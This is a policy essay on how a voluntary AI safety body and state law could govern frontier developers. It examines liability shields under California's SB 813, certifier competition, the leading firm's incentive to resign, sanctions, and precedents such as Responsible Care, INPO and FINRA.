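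Limiting the shield to misuse leaves developers responsible for many of their own mistakes. The shield would still weaken their reason to prevent misuse, so certifiers would have to check their precautions carefully. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illegal requests and making models more resistant to jailbreaks. Developers of open models often can't monitor use or stop others from removing safeguards, so they might struggle to qualify. Ball acknowledges that the answer for these models is unclear.

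Ball wants multiple certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Competition might produce better tests than one body would. But a certifier with three possible clients can't easily afford to lose the largest, which could move to a more lenient competitor. The government could reduce this danger by assigning developers to certifiers, though this would give up some of the competition he wants.

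Ball would have inspectors oversee the whole company instead of certifying each model, partly because developers update models so often. This lets inspectors examine models in internal use. But it is a poor basis for a liability shield if a careful company's certificate automatically covers a new model that nobody has examined. Inspectors could oversee the company continuously while the shield covered only models they had reviewed.

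### California's SB 813

California considered a much broader shield in Senate Bill 813. Fathom, an AI policy group where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

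The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a hypothetical case in which a company notices serious faults in the certified AI that drives its vehicles but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the AI's developer, because the company did not intend the death. The bill would also have rewarded companies for not looking for faults, since a company that never looked could hardly have intended the harm they caused.

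Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Certifiers would audit their own independence, and the attorney general could not modify their plans. The bill's opponents included both a business group, the California Chamber of Commerce, and a trial lawyers' group, the Consumer Attorneys of California. The trial lawyers argued that developers needed no special defence because they could already tell a court they had followed a good standard.

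In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken due care, but an injured person could rebut this with contrary evidence. Injured people already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would have protected developers far less than the defence. It could still have mattered early in a lawsuit, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

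By January 2026, an amended bill no longer included the presumption and proposed a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection in the bill, although an outdated cost estimate in the same document still mentions the presumption. TechNet, a trade association that had also opposed the earlier version with a complete defence, complained that the amended bill lacked "clear incentives". The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers later replaced the commission with the state's Government Operations Agency.

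Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, damages cap or presumption of due care. Its section 8898.4 has two provisions on liability:

- Failing to comply with a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable.
- If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

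A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence of care, but the injured person can still win. The clause applies whether or not the model passed the audit, so a bad result could also help the injured person. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says an audit can help mitigate liability, which is accurate, but an audit does not give the developer immunity. The trial lawyers had made much the same point about existing law, so the clause probably changes little.

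The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but developers don't have to use the new organisations. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered the state to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. A developer may pay the organisation that assesses it, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but assessors can still be paid by the companies they assess, which was the conflict behind the false audits in Gujarat.

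Legislatures can also require audits without offering legal protection in return. *SB 813 (McNerney)*, a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an Illinois bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, that requires annual outside audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. If leading firms will accept compulsory audits, the public has less reason to offer them a liability shield in exchange for cooperation.

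### Conditions for a shield

If a legislature grants developers a shield, it should require them to disclose everything they know about a model's relevant risks, including failed internal tests. A developer that hides a fault from the certifier should lose the shield for any harm the fault causes. Disclosure must continue after certification. Developers should also have to run regular tests, or they could avoid disclosing risks by not looking for them.

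The shield should never cover recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An exception for intentional harm alone is too narrow, as the pedestrian example shows. It is also hard to prove what a large company intended, because different employees may have known about the fault, approved the release and set the deadline.

A developer should lose protection from the moment it breaches a condition. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, immunity depended only on whether the model had a certificate when the injury occurred. Opponents pointed out that a developer could keep its immunity while the certifier prepared to withdraw the certificate. The court hearing the injured person's case should decide whether there was a breach, because a certifier might hesitate to find one against its largest client, especially if doing so would expose its own mistakes.

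The shield should also lapse after a set period, perhaps three years, unless the legislature renews it. End dates are useful but easy to extend. Congress originally enacted the Price-Anderson Act for ten years, then renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. An independent review of accidents, claims and certified models before each renewal vote would give legislators evidence other than the industry's own account.

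Injured third parties should keep their right to compensation. Unlike a customer who has accepted a limit on liability in a contract, a hospital attacked by somebody else's AI agent never agreed to the developer's terms or the safety body's rules. The law could require a certified developer to carry insurance and join a pool, then protect it only from claims above their combined limit. If the insurance and the pool together provided $5 billion, people injured in the accident from the incentive example could still recover all their losses. The developer's maximum cost would be predictable, and its insurer and the pool's other members would have reason to check its precautions.

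## Enforcement and the leading firm's power to leave

A vote cap, an independent council or a compulsory test binds a developer only while the developer is a member of the body. SAFA's founders are planning a voluntary organisation, so the leading firm could escape a rule by resigning. It may not have to resign, because the other members know it could and may soften the rule in advance.

### The participation condition

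A firm has a reason to stay as long as

$$C \le B + P,$$

where $C$ is the yearly cost of complying with the rules, $B$ is the benefit of membership and $P$ is the penalty for being outside. The cost includes delayed releases as well as dues and tests. The benefit might be early warning of attacks on the firm's models. The penalty is whatever outsiders do to a developer without a certificate, such as refusing to buy from it.

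Suppose each point on the earlier 0-to-100 strictness scale costs the leading firm $5 million a year, mostly in delayed sales. If membership brings it $120 million a year and being outside would cost it $80 million a year, staying is worth $200 million a year, so it will accept a strictness of up to 40. The other firms may have the votes to set strictness at 60, but that would cost the leader $300 million a year, so it would leave.

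Each point of strictness might cost a smaller developer only $1 million, because it has fewer sales to delay. If $B+P$ is $80 million for that firm, it would accept a strictness of up to 80. But when every member follows the same rules, the body can't raise strictness above 40 without losing the member it most needs.

The limit will often be lowest for the leading firm. A month's delay costs that firm more than it costs a rival with fewer customers, and the leading firm loses fewer sales without a certificate because people want the best model anyway.

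The leader's departure can also cause other firms to leave. Suppose that, at a strictness of 40, a second firm pays $80 million a year to comply and would lose $110 million by leaving. If $50 million of that loss is the value of knowing that the leader follows the same rules, the second firm would lose only $60 million by leaving once the leader has gone. That is less than it pays to comply, so it would be better off leaving too.

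Only the leading firm knows its own costs, so it can threaten to resign over a rule that it could easily afford. The body can't tell from the firm's accounts whether the threat is serious, but it can ask banks, insurers and government buyers what they would do if the firm resigned. If most of them would stop doing business with it, the threat is probably a bluff.

The bylaws should at least prevent a firm from resigning to escape a particular decision. They could require a year's notice and keep any halt in force until the firm has fixed the fault, even if its membership ends first. The body might have to sue to enforce these terms, which is another reason to keep a financial reserve.

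### Choosing a friendlier certifier

A firm that leaves may still be able to get a certificate from another certifier. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), a product's owner picks a certifier, which examines the product and may demand changes before buyers decide whether they want it. Certifiers that sympathise less with the owner are less likely to approve the product, but their approval persuades more buyers.

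A simplified version with numbers shows why this favours a strong firm. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers see only whether the model has a certificate. If the certifier's pass mark is $t$, certified models score $(100+t)/2$ on average. Customers who insist on an expected score of at least $m$ will therefore buy only if

$$t \ge 2m-100.$$

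Customers might insist on an expected score of 80 for an ordinary model, so its developer needs a certifier with a pass mark of 60 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The leading firm's model may be so useful that customers accept an expected score of 60. A pass mark of 20 is then enough, and the firm's chance of passing doubles to 80 per cent. If SAFA's pass mark is 60 and another certifier's is 20, the leading firm has a good reason to use the other certifier.

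Lerner and Tirole likewise find that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole later compared real standards organisations in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* and found a pattern consistent with this. Organisations that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions and tended to attract the better standards. This is only indirect evidence about safety certificates, because concessions in technical standards largely concern patents.

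Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards. This conclusion is plausible when the people who choose a product bear the consequences of its faults, but it is a poor guide to AI safety because accidents can injure people who never chose the model.

A single certifier would not entirely solve the problem either, because a body desperate to keep its leading member can lower its own pass mark to 20.

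### From private warnings to expulsion

The body's sanctions differ in what they cost the leading firm and in what they cost the body itself.

| Sanction | Cost to the leading firm | Cost to the body |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Little, unless something worse will follow | Almost nothing |
| Published finding | Lost sales, if customers act on it | Perhaps a lawsuit |
| Fine | The sum, if the firm pays | A quarrel with its largest payer |
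| Suspended certificate for one model | Sales to customers who require a certificate | Complaints from those customers |
| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | The firm's dues and access to its models |

A private warning suits an honest mistake, but a firm can receive any number of them without changing what it does. The body could set a deadline with each warning and automatically publish the warning if the firm misses the deadline, so that going public wouldn't depend on anyone's courage.

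Fines are weaker than they look. A firm that is free to leave will not pay more than staying is worth, so the largest fine the body can collect is

$$F = B + P - C.$$

At a strictness of 30, the leader in the example spends $150 million a year on compliance, and staying is worth $50 million more than leaving. If it looks only a year ahead, it would rather resign than pay a fine above $50 million. A $50 million fine won't stop it from releasing a model early if it can earn $200 million by doing so.

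A deposit works better. Suppose each member pays $200 million when it joins and forfeits the money if it breaks a rule and leaves. This raises the cost of leaving by $200 million, and the body already holds the money. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract penalties that are out of proportion to the likely harm, so the bylaws should explain how the founders set the amount.

Expelling the leading firm as a sanction can hurt the body more than the firm. If A pays half the dues in the five-firm example, the body loses half its income by expelling it. Inspectors also lose access to the models they most need to see, and the remaining members must follow rules that their strongest competitor can now ignore. A firm close to its participation limit would lose almost nothing, because leaving was already nearly as attractive as staying.

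Suspending the certificate of a single model avoids most of this damage. The firm remains a member, the inspectors keep their access, and the body can restore the certificate once the firm fixes the fault. But the suspension hurts the firm only if customers, insurers or governments care about the certificate.

An unused sanction may also fail when the body needs it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an authority to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has exercised it or tested it in front of independent observers. A safety body could run such a test on each member every year by ordering it to withdraw a minor model for an hour and measuring how long the member takes to comply.

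### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, when its reputation was collapsing. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

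*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, describes how the programme worked. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 member companies, made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much companies should reduce pollution. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices.

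Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

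King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't prove that membership slowed their improvement. Firms with more to hide may have been keener to join. That would be no better for the programme, because a poor performer could then use its membership as a "smoke screen" against critics and courts.

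Membership met the participation condition because it placed little burden on firms and gave them a better reputation, so they had no reason to leave or to improve. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

An industry spokesman replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. He thinks effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government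 regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

Owners of American nuclear reactors had both from the start. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, inspect each site regularly and report to its managers in private. The industry's insurer considers the results when it sets premiums, so a bad review costs the owner money even if the public never hears of it.

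INPO had no power to close a reactor, but it could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant. The agency then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Two disclosures are weak evidence, and nuclear safety may have improved for other reasons. Unlike AI developers, most electricity companies had their own territories when INPO began, so an engineer who criticised another company's plant rarely gained customers for his employer. An accident at any plant could also turn the public against the whole industry. An AI developer might lose public trust after a rival's accident too, but it would also gain customers if the rival were delayed. SAFA should therefore copy INPO's route to a regulator but not its use of other companies'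 staff as inspectors.

### Compulsory membership

A broker can do almost no business outside FINRA. As long as brokerage remains profitable, FINRA can therefore make demands that would cause most members of a voluntary association to leave. Large brokers may still lobby for easy rules, but they can't credibly threaten to resign.

Thomas proposes the same arrangement for AI. A new federal agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's regulator, and Congress would require every developer above certain thresholds to join it. The Forum could suspend a model that a developer had released without completing the required tests, or impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum failed to act, the agency could sue to suspend the model. A leading firm would gain much less from intimidating the Forum if the agency could act alone.

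Even if membership were compulsory, banning the leading firm would be difficult. FINRA can expel almost any one broker with little disruption, but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, "each with outsized political and cultural influence". A ban on the leader could immediately cut off millions of customers, who would quickly complain to politicians. So the body would mostly need to act against individual models rather than whole firms, even with statutory backing.

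### Outside pressure without compulsory membership

Until Congress acts, the penalty for being outside the body has to come from another source, such as government contracts. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 to use eight AI companies' technology on its classified networks. If the department required a SAFA certificate for such work, a developer that resigned could lose both the contract and some credibility with other buyers.

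But a department that depends on the leading firm's model may be as reluctant to exclude it as the safety body is to expel it. Officials can also use contracts to punish a company for other reasons. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, and a court later struck the decision down, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). A certificate requirement would be safer if the department applied it to every bidder and published it before asking for bids.

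Insurers helped INPO, but they would have less influence over the largest AI developer, which can pay for many accidents itself. They also struggle with disasters and new technology. Thomas notes that a single airliner can carry $2 billion of insurance, four times what private insurers offer a nuclear plant. Insurers that cover cyberattacks took decades to reduce their clients' risk, and then did so mainly by insisting on ordinary precautions such as prompt software updates. AI insurers could probably enforce similar precautions, but they would be poor judges of a new frontier model.

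A cloud provider could require safety certificates in its contracts with developers. This might work on a small developer with one supplier, but it would not work on Google, which runs its own data centres. A supplier that earns billions from the leading firm also has little reason to stop serving it.

State audit laws like the one proposed in Illinois, which would require yearly audits, are more promising because they would also apply to firms that leave SAFA or never join. If a state accepted SAFA's audit as proof of compliance, membership would also save a firm the cost of a separate one. But President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to block state regulation of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

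The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, including by breaking some public promises. SAFA could therefore have each member publicly promise to obey the council's halts. A firm that secretly released a halted model would then risk a federal case as well as a dispute with the council.

The FTC puts some pressure on a firm to keep its promises, but for a first deception it can usually get only an order, with fines if the firm violates it. A firm can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. In early 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its guarantee about the safety of new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Members should therefore promise to give a year's notice before they withdraw.

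### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 fits the participation condition almost too well, since six competitors could all sign it because it asked so little of them. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It is only 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its commitments in full:

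- Each company will run "robust internal controls" on its models during training and deployment, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats.
- An internal team will make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from these teams and auditors.

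The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It came with no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start".

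The companies agreed to the first deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to the White House's statement, quoted by CNA, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

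These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the audit will be harder to judge, because a company can choose its own auditor and the quoted parts of the statement don't specify who decides whether a control is good enough. They also don't specify what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, asks whether a positive audit would protect a company from prosecution and whether sanctions could include a ban.

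The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for audit standards, according to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco (*EUA*, 2026). This could give the Forum some of the work that SAFA's founders had planned for their new body. Nvidia and xAI were not among the six member firms on the Forum's board in its 2024–2025 annual report, so they would have to join or follow standards that others wrote.

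Earlier promises of this kind became less certain when the presidency changed hands. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump won the 2024 election, only some of the 16 signatories it asked said they would keep them, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. This is a reason not to rely on the present accord after January 2029, though declining to comment doesn't prove that a company abandoned its promises.

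### Meta and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Meta signed the accord although Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The two positions are compatible because the accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg accepted auditors that Meta can choose and a committee of Meta's own board. A council that could halt a Meta model would be harder to reconcile with his position. Nvidia's Huang has similarly called AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, ETV Bharat reports.

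Their objection has some merit, because a mistake in a common standard would affect every developer at once, while separate standards let companies learn from each other's failures. But companies can learn this way only if they disclose those failures, and the people harmed in the meantime have no say in which developer makes the mistake.

A different group of companies has already formed another organisation, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen founding members and had more than 120 by early August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving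 agents and near misses, and the alliance would warn those affected and look for recurring failures.

The alliance competes with SAFA's plan to write rules for incident reports, but not with its plans to test models before release. Many of the alliance's members use AI or defend networks against it, so they may notice failures that a developer misses. But if a bank reported an incident to the alliance and the developer reported a similar one to SAFA, both organisations might miss the pattern. The two should at least exchange reports of serious incidents.

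A firm that left SAFA could also join the alliance and call itself a member of a safety organisation. Customers might not notice that it had moved from a body that could suspend its certificate to one that mainly shared information. To make the switch more obvious, SAFA could publish a list of former members, showing when each left and any unresolved findings.

### Private rules and public law

Many critics think no private charter can be enough. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, said that self-regulation had consistently failed to make technology companies obey even existing laws. The participation condition gives a more precise reason to agree with them, which is that even a well-drafted charter can't require more from the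 leading firm than membership and outside pressure are worth to it.

Some proposed limits go far beyond what a voluntary body could impose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they mostly publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving their models. Outside auditors with extensive access would check how developers divided their computing power. A leading firm would almost certainly resign from a private body that voted for this.

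INPO was a private body that seems to have worked, but it does not refute the critics, because it could call on a regulator.

The argument for private rules is mainly about speed. After the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made obsolete an earlier congressional report on AI and its proposals for legislation. Robinson said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. A safety body could replace a leaked test question much faster than Congress could amend a statute.

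Private rules can also become law later. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They recommend that developers first publish who can stop a model, then give an outsider that power by contract, and finally accept a law. This order is sensible, but people remember the safeguards that lasted, so a list of past safeguards will leave out many voluntary promises that failed.

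Government backing has its own dangers. The Center for American Progress reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access. In August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it. The first case is evidence that a government can stop a leading firm's model immediately. Both cases support publishing rules that apply to every developer. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing would be hard to use against one disfavoured company, while judgements about each company's risk would be easier to abuse.

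A law can strengthen private rules without containing every rule itself. Suppose a statute sets a minimum strictness of 20 for all developers, whether or not they belong to the body. The leader in the earlier example would then spend $100 million a year on compliance even if it resigned, so leaving would save it less. It would stay in the body up to a strictness of 60 instead of 40. The body could write and update the stricter rules, and an agency could reverse them.

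A fixed legal minimum would lose value as models improved. If the standard were worth 20 this year but only 5 next year, the body's limit would fall back to 45. Congress should therefore let the agency raise the minimum without a new statute, after public comment and with a right of appeal to the courts.
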